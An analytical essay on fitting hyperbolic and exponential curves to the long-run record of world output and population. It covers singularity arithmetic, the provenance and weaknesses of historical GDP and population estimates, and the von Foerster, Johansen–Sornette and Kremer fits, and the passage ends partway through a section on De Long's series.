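# Hyperbolic and exponential extrapolation of world output, and how the result depends on the data

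## How a growth rate that rises with output leads to infinity

Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has grown for thousands of years, and growth has sped up, so that a doubling that once took many centuries now takes a couple of decades. Several researchers have fitted curves to this record to describe it and, with varying caution, to extend it into the future. An exponential curve has the same growth rate at every level of output, so output is finite at every future date. If growth is hyperbolic instead, the growth rate rises as a power of output, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, around the middle of this century in some fits.

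### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 each, a common figure for bare subsistence. His figure for 2019 is $74 trillion, twice that for 2000. Both amounts are in 1990 dollars, so inflation does not count as growth.

A growth rate is the proportional increase in a year, so output that goes from 100 to 103 has grown by 3%. GWP is the number of people multiplied by average output per person. If there are 1% more people and each produces 2% more, GWP grows by about 3%. These two components can behave very differently. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for about 150 years, while the growth rate of GWP has risen a great deal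 over the last 10,000 years.

When growth is slow, a doubling time is easier to grasp than a percentage. At a constant rate, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual percentage growth, so 3% growth doubles output in about 23 years. Roodman's figures for 10,000 BCE and 2019 are about fifteen and a half doublings apart. If those doublings had been evenly spaced over the 12,000 years, each would have taken about 775 years, but the most recent one took 19.

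### The growth equation

The simplest way to express a growth rate that depends on the size of the economy is

growth rate = s × output^B

Here s is a constant that depends on the units, and the scale exponent B measures how strongly growth responds to size. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (June 2020), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues first noticed in 1960 how well an equation of this form fits long records of human population. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

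Exponential growth is the single case B = 0. Output to the power zero is 1 at every size, so the growth rate is simply s. Von Foerster and colleagues had a good way of explaining what is special about this case, which Roodman retells. Take two separate populations, each growing at 2% a year. Count them as one population and it also grows at 2%. Exponential growth therefore needs no contact between the members of a population, and nothing changes when there are more of them. A positive B means that size helps, for instance because people copy each other's inventions. Merge two equal economies with B = 1 and the growth rate doubles; with B = 0.5 it rises by a factor of 1.41. A negative B would mean that crowding or competition for resources slows growth down. (B stands in for a fuller model, with several inputs to production.)

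B is an awkward number to think with. It is easier to ask how much output has to rise for its growth rate to double. Call that multiple the growth-doubling factor, F. When output rises by the factor F, the equation multiplies the growth rate by F^B, and this has to equal 2. So

F = 2^(1/B)

B = 1 gives F = 2, so every doubling of output doubles the growth rate. B = 0.5 gives F = 4, and Roodman's 0.55 gives about 3.5. Most estimates of F lie between about 2 and 5. When B = 0, F is undefined because the growth rate does not depend on output.

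### Why the waiting times have a finite sum

Suppose that F is 4 and that output takes 40 years to rise fourfold. By then the growth rate has doubled. Throughout the next fourfold rise, the growth rate is twice what it was at the same point in the previous one, so the rise takes 20 years. The following rises take 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and so on. The sequence never ends, but 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … adds up to 80 years, twice the length of the first rise. Within 80 years output has quadrupled infinitely many times, and so has passed every finite amount. Mathematicians call the date when this happens a finite-time singularity.

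The argument works for any fixed, finite F above 1, not only 4, because the waits halve at every step and their sum is always twice the first. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog post about the same mathematics, gives an example with F = 2. A world of 100 million people in 1 CE doubles its population in a thousand years, then in 500, then in 250, then in 125, reaching 1.6 billion in 1875. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into the 125 years before 2000.

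Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, write that growth reaches infinity in finite time if the growth rate increases with "any arbitrarily small positive power" of size. This is correct, but a small enough exponent makes the growth rate rise arbitrarily slowly as output grows. With B = 0.01, output would have to rise by a factor of about 10^30 for its growth rate to double.

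### How much time is left

The date of the singularity comes most easily from the reciprocal of the growth rate, which is a length of time. At 3% a year it is 1/0.03, or about 33 years. Write g for the growth rate. Under the growth equation a 1% rise in output raises g by B%, so g itself grows at the rate B × g, and it follows that 1/g falls by exactly B years in every year that passes. A quantity that starts at 33 years and loses B years per year reaches zero after 33/B years. When 1/g is zero, g is infinite. Hence

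time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 3% growth, the formula gives about 33 years until output reaches infinity if B = 1, 61 years if B = 0.55 and 133 years if B = 0.25. In a separate calculation, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* has an economy growing at 1% a year reach infinity after about 200 years, which matches the formula's result for B = 0.5.

The full path of output, which Roodman obtains by solving the growth equation, is

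output after t years = (Y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

where Y₀ is output at the start. With T for the time left, the same solution reads Y₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−1/B). As t approaches T the bracket shrinks to zero, and a negative power of something close to zero is enormous. Halfway to the singularity the bracket equals one half, and output has risen by 2^(1/B), which is F. That is the halving argument again: the first F-fold rise uses up half the time, the next one half of what remains.

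Under this formula, the growth rate would take nine-tenths of the time left before output becomes infinite to rise from 3% to 30%, and output would grow by a factor of 10^(1/B) over that period.

| B | F | Years to infinity from 3% growth | Years until growth is 30% | Rise in output by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33 | 30 | 10-fold |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 61 | 55 | 66-fold |
| 0.5 | 4 | 67 | 60 | 100-fold |
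| 0.25 | 16 | 133 | 120 | 10,000-fold |
| 0 | none | never | never | no rise is enough |

The last column is perhaps more informative than the date when output becomes infinite. In the equation, an economy with B = 0.25 reaches a singularity, as one with B = 1 does, but it must become ten thousand times larger before it grows at 30% a year. Many things that the equation leaves out could affect growth over such a range.

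The same arithmetic can be applied to the past. In the series that Roodman used, as Davidson reads it, GWP growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. The growth equation with B = 0.55 gives roughly 5,450 and 545 years. This resemblance is why people find the curve appealing, but it is not independent confirmation, because the 0.55 comes from the same series and the ancient figures are very rough. By the same equation, the next tenfold increase should have taken about 55 years, but growth has not reached 30%.

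That shortfall also affects the date. Roodman's model, fitted to the whole record, has a median explosion year of 2047. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate in 2019, a curve with the same B would take 49 years to reach infinity, which puts the date at about 2068. A singularity date is therefore hard to interpret without the starting growth rate.

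On a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and the years remaining, the solution is a straight line. Roodman drew such a line for GWP, with output reaching infinity in 2047. On that line, GWP is $500 trillion ten years before the end, $30.7 quadrillion one year before, and $1.9 quintillion about a month before. Each tenfold cut in the time left multiplies output by roughly 60, and because the time left can be cut tenfold indefinitely, output grows without limit.

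Roodman does not expect output to be infinite in 2047 or at any other time. The equation treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps, each of which spreads around the globe instantly. Real innovations take time to adopt, and with a delay of any fixed length, output becomes very large but never infinite. Johansen and Sornette regard singularities as idealisations that signal a change of regime, after which some other rule must apply. Still, the economist Robert Solow had reason to be suspicious of models that reach infinity by a finite date. He remarked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually, and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

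### Growth that speeds up for ever without reaching infinity

Growth is superexponential if its rate rises over time. All hyperbolic growth is superexponential, but some superexponential curves never reach infinity. Whether a curve does depends on whether F stays fixed.

Suppose that the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output instead of with a power of it. Each doubling of output then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, say one percentage point. If the growth rate starts at 3%, output must double three times, an eightfold rise, for it to reach 6%. Going from 6% to 12% takes six more doublings, a 64-fold rise, and going from 12% to 24% takes twelve, a rise of about 4,100-fold. F, the factor by which output must rise to double the growth rate, therefore increases as the economy grows. The larger rise needed and the faster growth cancel exactly, so every doubling of the growth rate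 takes the same time, 48 years in this example. After 480 years the growth rate is about a thousand times its starting value. Output is by then too large to have any practical meaning, but it remains finite then and at every later date.

In this example, successive doublings of output take about 20 years, 15, 13, 11 and so on. These times keep shrinking, but their sum has no limit, for the same reason that 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + … has none. With a constant F, each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before (68% at B = 0.55), so the sum is finite. Shrinking doubling times therefore lead to a singularity only if they shrink quickly enough.

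Such growth is called double-exponential, because the logarithm of output itself grows exponentially. Roodman discusses an example from 1988, a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. Its solutions can accelerate without end, but none has a singularity. Michael Kremer's later version of the model replaced the logarithms with powers, which made a singularity possible.

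*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of economic models, reaches the same kind of curve by a different route. In one of its simplest cases, machines can do all the work that people do, including building more machines. If each machine builds a fixed number of new ones per year, output eventually grows exponentially. If that number rises at a constant percentage rate, growth is double-exponential. This acceleration comes from the passage of time, since the improvement in machines does not depend on the size of the economy. An earlier version of the survey distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion, using terms from Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound over time; in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

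Over a limited range of output, a power rule and a logarithmic rule for the growth rate can be hard to tell apart. With B = 0.1, a tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by 1.26 under the power rule and by 1.23 under a logarithmic rule with the same starting point and initial slope. Historical data as poor as those for world output could not distinguish the two, although only the power rule leads to infinite output in finite time. With B = 0.55 the multipliers are 3.5 and 2.3, and a long record is more likely to show the difference. Even then, the infinity depends on the equation continuing to hold at levels of output that nobody has observed.

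### Two meanings of "hyperbolic"

When B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, and output is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches infinity. This growth is called hyperbolic because the graph of output against time is a hyperbola. Growth with B = 0.55 also reaches infinity, but it is not hyperbolic in this strict sense. Many writers use the word for any positive B, and some use it for any long run of shrinking doubling times.

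Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) uses "hyperbolic" in the strict sense. Its "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" is that the growth rate of total output tended to rise "in proportion with" the size of the world economy, from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Paul Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* uses the term more loosely. It lists how long each successive doubling of world output took from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, after which the doubling times lengthen again. If growth were strictly hyperbolic, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. In this list, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one varies from a third to one, even before the lengthening begins.

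AI Impacts gives both kinds of description on one page. It says growth rates rise "roughly linearly" with the size of the economy, which would mean B = 1. But it also says each doubling of the economy multiplies the yearly increase in output by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4. Exponential growth would multiply that increase by 2 and strictly hyperbolic growth by 4, so these numbers correspond to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

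It is clearer to call growth "hyperbolic" for any positive B and "strictly hyperbolic" only when B = 1. Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, which is nine standard errors below 1. Within his model, this is strong evidence against strictly hyperbolic growth, but the estimate still implies a singularity because it is positive. To rule out the singularity, a critic has to show that B is zero or negative, or that the growth rate does not follow a power of output.

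## Where the figures for past world output come from

Every estimate of B starts from a table of dates and GWP figures, and most of the period it covers predates national accounts. For that period, researchers multiply an estimate of world population by an estimate of income per person, which is usually little more than a guess. Population affects the result far more. In Roodman's series, output rose about 460-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while population rose 260-fold and income per person 1.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for nine-tenths of that growth. Between 1820 and 2019, income per person contributed more than population, rising nearly fourteenfold while population rose sevenfold.

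The economist Robin Hanson (2000) argues that the early figures are usable because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until about 1500, so a reasonable estimate of population gives a reasonable estimate of output. This is a fair point about the level of output, but the growth equation uses growth rates, and a moderate error in the output estimate for one date can badly distort the growth rates before and after it.

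### Population

The oldest figures come from an article that Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For 300,000 BCE, he multiplied an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. Later work has not clearly improved on his figures. Roodman checked a 1984 estimate of half a million people and found that its stated density and area multiply to 9.65 million. Geneticists have inferred a population bottleneck about 2 million years ago, but their method covers only the ancestors of people now living, and many others may have been alive at the time. Roodman therefore kept Deevey's figures, as Michael Kremer had done in 1993.

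For the period after 10,000 BCE, the most influential source is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which adds up regional estimates to get world totals. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, calls the method behind all such tables "educated guess-work". McEvedy and Jones joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky". The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben said that for his 1979 estimates he collated published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. In 1977 John Durand graded Colin Clark's estimates from A to D. Most got a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a rate of population growth instead of using data from that place and time. Growth rates calculated from such estimates therefore only reproduce the assumed rate.

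These tables mostly agree, and Roodman notes that they rarely differ by more than 30% at the same date. But their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the authors copied and adjusted each other's numbers. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from decades earlier. Kremer used McEvedy and Jones for 10,000 BCE to 1900 CE and Deevey for earlier dates. The economist Angus Maddison also drew on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, and Massimo Livi-Bacci appears to have copied Biraben. De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998) uses Kremer's figures and remarks that the similarity of the various series does not make them correct.

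The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which climate modellers use to map past land use, also takes most of its population figures before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, Livi-Bacci and Maddison, and supplements them with figures for provinces and single countries (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017, *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*). Its totals for the ancient world are higher than those in McEvedy and Jones. HYDE gives 232 million for 1 CE, against about 170 million, and 19 million for 5000 BCE, against 5 million. Newberry's description of HYDE as essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones, apart from these additions and better modern data, therefore overstates the likeness for this period.

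The disagreement about 5000 BCE matters a great deal for the shape of the curve. Both sources put the population in 10,000 BCE at about 4 million. With McEvedy and Jones's figures, population then grows by 0.004% a year until 5000 BCE and by 0.07% a year from then until 1 CE, a sixteenfold acceleration. With HYDE's, the rates are 0.03% and 0.05%, and growth does not even double. (HYDE has since reached version 3.5, but the major updates that Klein Goldewijk (2025), in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, lists concern the onset of farming and the use of land, not ancient population.)

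### Maddison's income estimates

Nearly all the figures for income per person derive from Maddison's estimates. In *The World Economy* (2001), a book for the OECD, and in later revisions, he estimated world output for the benchmark years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and for many later years. Only one benchmark year, 1000, falls between 1 and 1500.

Maddison combined recent estimates of how incomes compared across countries with long series of growth rates, as Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues explain in *Rebasing "Maddison"* (2018). His figure for income in 1700 is therefore calculated backwards from a modern estimate using growth rates. He measured income in 1990 international dollars, which convert currencies by what they buy rather than at market exchange rates. Some of the growth rates for the centuries before 1820 were round-number assumptions. De Long reports that in the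 1990s Maddison preferred to assume that, from 1500 to 1820, income stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and by 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

Since Maddison's death in 2010, a group of researchers has continued his work as the Maddison Project. In *The Maddison Project*, Bolt and van Zanden (2014) reviewed new research, most of it about the period before 1820. This research revised the income estimates for early modern Western Europe and confirmed Maddison's estimates for Asia. The project has also studied how much estimates of historical incomes depend on which year's prices are used to compare them. One comparison, which the OECD published, concluded that Maddison's 1990 prices still give the most plausible results.

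The latest release, the 2023 version, covers 169 countries up to 2022 (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024, *Maddison Project Database 2023*). It includes estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution, as the Groningen Growth and Development Centre announced in April 2024. Some country series start in 1 CE, but the release has no world total before 1820, and Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* page dates the regional estimates only from 1820. Adding up the places that have earlier figures would not give a reliable world total. When Newberry considered summing the project's regions, the totals behaved oddly, which suggested that parts of the world were missing and that the missing parts changed over time.

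A recently updated chart of world output since 1 CE can therefore still rest on old estimates. Our World in Data (2026) updated its series in July 2026, but the series joins the 2023 release to Maddison's own 2010 database to reach back to 1 CE. Baselight's *Global GDP In The Last Millennia* (2022), a catalogue entry for an earlier version, explains that the series works backwards from the 1820 value using growth rates.

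### De Long's series

De Long, an economist at Berkeley, published his estimates in 1998, when Maddison's world figures reached back only to 1820. His series starts in 1 million BCE. He used Kremer's population table and needed an income figure for each date in it.

To get one, De Long compared Maddison's world incomes with the growth rate of world population from 1820 until about the Second World War. The two rose together closely: when population growth was one percentage point a year faster, income per person was $1,165 higher. He then ran the relation backwards. For each date before 1820 he calculated how fast population was growing and read off the income that went with it. The incomes in his table match a simple formula:

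income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

Around 1 CE, population was growing by about 0.055% a year, which adds $64 to a base of $340 and gives De Long's figure of $404. Around 1000 CE, it was growing by about 0.132% a year, which adds $154 and gives $494. The calculation uses no evidence about wages, harvests or trade in either period.

The method rests on Malthusian reasoning. If people's ability to produce food limits their numbers, a rise in income lets more children survive, so faster population growth indicates higher income. De Long offers the method to readers who are "enough of a Malthusian" to accept this. Roodman objects that the slope comes from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits, and may be of little use for the millennia when those limits held. The objection seems right to me as a matter of method, since there is no reason to assume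 that the slope was the same in both periods.

The averaging is also a problem, because De Long smoothed each growth rate over three neighbouring intervals regardless of their length. For 1 CE, a 13-year interval counts as much as one of 200 years. The averaging also gives odd results around the Black Death in the mid-fourteenth century. Income in 1300 is only $331 because the average includes the later fall in population between 1340 and 1400. Income in 1400 is $476 because the average includes growth as late as 1600.

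De Long then adjusted the figures for new goods. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices, but does not account for the benefit of being able to buy new kinds of goods, such as antibiotics or telephones. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. If the range of goods has therefore grown fourfold, and real income is proportional to purchasing power times the number of available goods, income has grown four times as much since 1800 as Maddison's figures imply. De Long in effect calls this step "somewhat arbitrary", and he also published a version without it. He labels that version "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, whose argument inspired the adjustment.

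The adjustment raises the growth in income per person between 1800 and 2000 from 8.5-fold to 34-fold. Income rises from $195 to $6,539 with the adjustment, and from $722 to $6,103 without it. Growth rates before 1800 are the same in both versions, because the adjustment divides every earlier figure by the same 3.7. Roodman rejects the adjustment because it puts all the improvement in goods into the industrial era, although goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. AI Impacts uses the unadjusted version, and Newberry prefers it too.

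A further version includes the new-goods adjustment and holds income per person at $115 before 1500, so output in that period is population multiplied by $115. When De Long reprinted the paper in 2014 on the website of Equitable Growth, a research organisation, he wrote that his thinking on many of the issues had changed, and he described the income estimates as "largely-Malthusian".

### Roodman's composite series

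Roodman assembled his series from several of these sources. Population comes from Deevey before 10,000 BCE, from McEvedy and Jones until 1400, from Maddison between 1500 and 2010, and from the United Nations after that. Income stays at Maddison's subsistence figure of $400 until 10,000 BCE. From 1 CE it follows Maddison's benchmark years, with the Maddison Project's 2014 revisions for Western Europe, and the last few years use growth rates from the International Monetary Fund.

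That leaves many dates with a population estimate but no income estimate. Roodman filled them in by assuming that between two benchmarks the logarithm of income changes in proportion to the change in the logarithm of population. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, population rises from 4 million to 168 million and income from $400 to $467, so income rises about 3% with each doubling of population. For 1000 BCE, when population was 50 million, the rule gives $444.

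The same rule gives very different relations between population and income in other periods. Between 1 and 1000 CE, Maddison's estimate of income per person falls while population rises, so each doubling of population lowers income by about 5%. Between 1000 and 1500, each doubling raises it by about 56%. In Roodman's table, population grows by 0.19% a year in the eleventh century, from which the rule gives output growth of 0.31% a year.

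Roodman points out that the rule probably fails for Europe after the Black Death, when historians think average income rose because the survivors had more land each. In his world series, income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell. In his separate series for France, which he compiled as a stand-in for the world's most productive economies, income per person rises by 26% over the same century. From 1280, the French series draws on a study of wages and prices in sources such as the records of building work at Chartres Cathedral.

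### How the series compare

All the amounts below are in 1990 international dollars. The columns headed "adjusted" include De Long's allowance for new goods.

| Year | Income: Roodman | Income: De Long, unadjusted | Income: De Long, adjusted | GWP (billions): Roodman | GWP: De Long, unadjusted | GWP: De Long, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 400 | 344 | 93 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
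| 5000 BCE | 404 | 381 | 103 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 1000 BCE | 444 | 471 | 127 | 22 | 24 | 6.4 |
| 1 CE | 467 | 404 | 109 | 78 | 69 | 19 |
| 1000 | 453 | 494 | 133 | 120 | 131 | 35 |
| 1500 | 625 | 512 | 138 | 274 | 218 | 59 |
| 1700 | 658 | 607 | 164 | 397 | 370 | 100 |
| 1950 | 2,104 | 2,138 | 1,622 | 5,318 | 5,379 | 4,082 |
| 2000 | 6,057 | 6,103 | 6,539 | 36,806 | 38,282 | 41,017 |

De Long's unadjusted output is within about 20% of Roodman's at every date in the table, but the growth rates differ more. Between 1 and 1000 CE, income per person falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's figures and rises from $404 to $494 under De Long's method. Output therefore grows by 0.043% a year in Roodman's series and by 0.065% in De Long's. From 1000 to 1500, output grows faster in Roodman's series, at 0.17% a year compared with 0.10% in De Long's. Between the two periods, the growth rate roughly quadruples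 in Roodman's series and rises by a little over half in De Long's.

Roodman counts this against De Long, whose method failed to predict the figures that Maddison later published for years before 1820. The test is weaker because Maddison's figures for 1 and 1000 CE are also rough estimates, and a 3% fall over a thousand years is far smaller than the plausible error in them.

### Error ranges and interpolated points

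HYDE is unusual in including error ranges for its population figures. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±10% for 1800, ±25% for 1700, ±50% for 850 and ±75% for 1 CE. For 10,000 BCE their text gives ±95%, but the range they report, from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million around a central estimate of 4.4 million, amounts to ±100%, the figure Roodman quotes. They based the ranges partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and they don't state how likely the true figure is to fall within them. They made the ranges deliberately wide. For 1 CE, published estimates run from 27% below HYDE's figure to 42% above it, well within the ±75% range.

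Such ranges make early growth rates very uncertain. HYDE's range is 58 to 406 million people for 1 CE and 176 to 568 million for 1000 CE, so population could have grown almost tenfold between those dates, by 0.23% a year, or fallen by more than half. The true rate is unlikely to be near either extreme, because an author who guesses too low for one date will probably guess too low for the other, and errors in the same direction partly cancel in a growth rate. Still, the central estimate of 0.03% a year is small compared with the uncertainty around it.

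Roodman uses these percentages to give less weight to older observations. The weight is 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the error range as a fraction, so an observation from 10,000 BCE counts a third as much as a modern one, and one from 1 CE a little under half. The ranges describe error in population, but he applies them to output, which also includes any error in income. Nobody has published comparable ranges for the ancient incomes in these series.

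Roodman did not use HYDE's population figures themselves, because HYDE fills the gaps between older estimates to get evenly spaced dates. That is useful for a climate model, which needs a population for every period, but it can mislead anyone who is studying growth. If researchers have estimates of output only for 1 CE and 1000 CE, they can assume a constant growth rate and calculate a value for each century in between, which turns two rows of data into eleven. The nine new rows add no evidence, so if they are included in a regression as observations, the standard error will be smaller than the evidence justifies. The data will also show ten successive centuries of identical growth, but only because the researchers assumed it when they filled the gap.

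Roodman's own series has a milder form of this problem. Of its 21 dates from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, only 10,000 BCE, 1 CE and 1000 CE have an income figure that does not depend on the interpolation rule. Any information in the other 18 rows comes from the population estimates, so those rows provide no separate evidence about living standards.

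## The case for one accelerating trend

The simplest reading of the record is that one growth equation, with the same s and B throughout, describes world population or output from prehistory to the present. On this view, growth temporarily ran ahead of the trend after the invention of farming and again after industrialisation, but the equation did not change. The main attraction of this reading is that two or three numbers summarise a record in which growth rates differ by a factor of thousands. People using different methods over sixty years have also kept finding a positive B, but they have not agreed on its size, and their fits are not independent because the population tables copy from one another.

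### Von Foerster's hyperbola

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three members of an electrical engineering department, made the first fit in *Doomsday*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to repeat another. They reasoned that people, unlike most species, can communicate and form coalitions, and that a large coalition may cope with natural hazards better than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of population, and estimated the power by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data.

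Written as a growth equation, their result has a B of 1.01, almost exactly strictly hyperbolic. The fitted curve is

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

In 1960, with 67 years left, this gives 2.8 billion people, while the true number was about 3 billion. The typical gap between the curve and the data was 7%. The estimated date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal falls in mid-November, and the 13th of that month is a Friday, so they gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer and Roodman both assume this was a joke.

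Von Foerster and colleagues also extended their curve backwards, and it gave about 200,000 people a million years ago. Deevey's estimate, published two months earlier, was 125,000. The two figures are close, given that the curve was fitted only to the last two thousand years. The curve is less accurate for 10,000 BCE, when it gives about 16 million people, four times the usual estimate. Extended far enough back, it gives an absurd result, placing the first lone human about 200 billion years ago.

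They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population figures available to each. This would be good evidence for a single law, since each forecast would use only data from before its own time. But they did not show the calculations, and Charlemagne had no estimates of world population.

The forecast held up for a generation. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population in 1994, halfway between the article and its doomsday, was ahead of schedule. By the figures in Roodman's table, however, population and the forecast were about equal that year, at 5.6 billion, and population had fallen relative to the curve since 1980, when it was 12% above. The curve has since risen far above the actual population, and the doomsday date passed in November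 2026.

### A later date from a more flexible curve

Forty years after the first fit, Johansen and Sornette repeated it with United Nations population figures, De Long's output series and several stock-market indices. The data did not determine the date at which the curve reaches infinity, because many combinations of date and exponent fitted almost equally well, with errors that differed by a few per cent at most. Fixing the date in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050 gave a tolerable fit to population each time, though the later dates fitted recent centuries better and early centuries worse. When they left the date free, the population curve reached infinity in 2078, with an exponent that corresponds to a B of about 0.53 and an F of 3.7. Von Foerster and colleagues had found an F of 2 in similar data that ended forty years earlier.

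Their better-known date, 2052 ± 10, comes from a curve with waves added. The data swing above and below any smooth path, and Johansen and Sornette treated part of this swing as real. Each wave is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio, so the waves crowd together as the final date approaches, and their timing helps to locate that date. Population and the economic series gave the same answer, which Johansen and Sornette attributed to the way population, capital and technology reinforce one another.

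The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They acknowledged that a curve with extra parameters is bound to fit better. For output and share prices, they fitted the power law to the logarithm of the series rather than to the series itself. In that fit, the growth rate rises with a power of the logarithm of output, and F increases as the economy grows. Output still becomes infinite at a definite date, but the shared date is not evidence for a fixed F.

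By their own account, population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years too early. They took the slowdown as a sign that the change of regime had begun, since friction and finite size smooth out a singularity before a real system reaches it. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because both acceleration and slowdown then support it.

### Kremer's regression

Fitting a curve to size over time tests the growth equation only indirectly. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) compared growth with size instead. He calculated the average population growth rate over each of 37 intervals since 1 million BCE and regressed these rates on the population at the start of each interval. The slope should be zero if size makes no difference to the growth rate, while strictly hyperbolic growth should produce a line with a positive slope that passes through the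 origin.

With population in billions and growth in per cent a year, he found a slope of 0.524 (standard error 0.026), so each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth. The intercept was −0.002 (standard error 0.036), which is consistent with a line through the origin. The fitted line gives growth of 0.85% for 1900, 1.6% for 1960 and 2.3% for 1980. Actual growth was 0.83%, 2.0% and 1.8%.

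Kremer pointed out that purely random errors in the data would make it harder to find that growth rises with population. If a table understates the population at one date, growth from that date looks too fast, so low population appears to go with rapid growth. A bias shared by all the estimates would be more serious, but he argued that McEvedy and Jones, his main source, seemed to picture population as jumping after a great invention and then levelling off, which is not the pattern he was looking for. He also found positive slopes in the tables of Deevey, Clark and Durand, but these add little because such tables have so much in common.

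The intervals range from a decade to 700,000 years, and an average over a long interval is less noisy than one over a short interval. Kremer therefore also ran the regression with each interval weighted by its length, which gives the longest one 70,000 times the weight of a decade. This puts the most weight on the oldest figures, which are the least reliable, but Kremer argued that early growth was so close to zero that even a large proportional error in it is tiny in absolute terms. The weighted regression gave a slope of 0.504, close to the unweighted result.

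To check whether the industrial era was producing the whole result, Kremer averaged growth over periods long enough for wars and epidemics to cancel out. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then until 1 CE, and by 0.073% from 1 to 1600. He also looked for a change in the relation at 1800. The weighted regression on the full sample showed none, but a break appeared when he stopped the data in 1960. This is a problem for the idea of a single law, because it suggests that the recent slowdown was masking an earlier jump.

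Kremer also offers evidence that is independent of the world series. He compared regions that had no technological contact with one another before 1500 and found that those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster growth in both technology and population. This supports an effect of population size on growth, but it cannot determine the value of B.

He thought the pattern was hard to explain in other ways. Few economic variables rise at an ever-increasing rate, and the calendar year explains almost nothing once the regression includes population. He saw no reason to prefer an explanation based on a string of separate historical events, though they might have produced the same record, when one simple rule backed by economic theory could explain it.

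### Two exponents from one table

The regressions described so far assume that B is 1. To estimate it, Kremer fitted

population growth = constant + K × population^B

Roodman quotes two of the results in Kremer's original table, 1.22 in one place and 1.03 in another. Both come from the weighted regression and differ only in the period covered. The 1.03 (standard error 0.081) uses every interval up to the 1980s. The 1.22 (standard error 0.112) stops with the 1960s, because Kremer thought the last two decades might already reflect the demographic transition. Leaving out those decades of flat growth makes the earlier acceleration look steeper. The exponent of 1.03 implies an F of 1.96, and 1.22 implies 1.76.

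The same table's two unweighted estimates, 1.43 for the full period and 0.907 for the period that stops earlier, were probably swapped. With an exponent of 1.43, population growth should have been more than twice as fast in the 1980s as in the 1950s, but in Kremer's data it was 1.8% in both. If the two estimates are switched back, dropping the two flat decades at the end raises the exponent with either method, from 0.9 to 1.4 without weights and from 1.03 to 1.22 with them.

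Kremer himself advised taking these exponents with a grain of salt, because a wide range of values fits the data nearly as well.

### Doubling times in De Long's series

Population is a proxy for the size of the economy, but two informal estimates use output directly. Both use the version of De Long's series that makes no allowance for new goods. From this series, AI Impacts estimates a B of 0.5 to 0.75, without a standard error, which corresponds to an F between 2.5 and 4.

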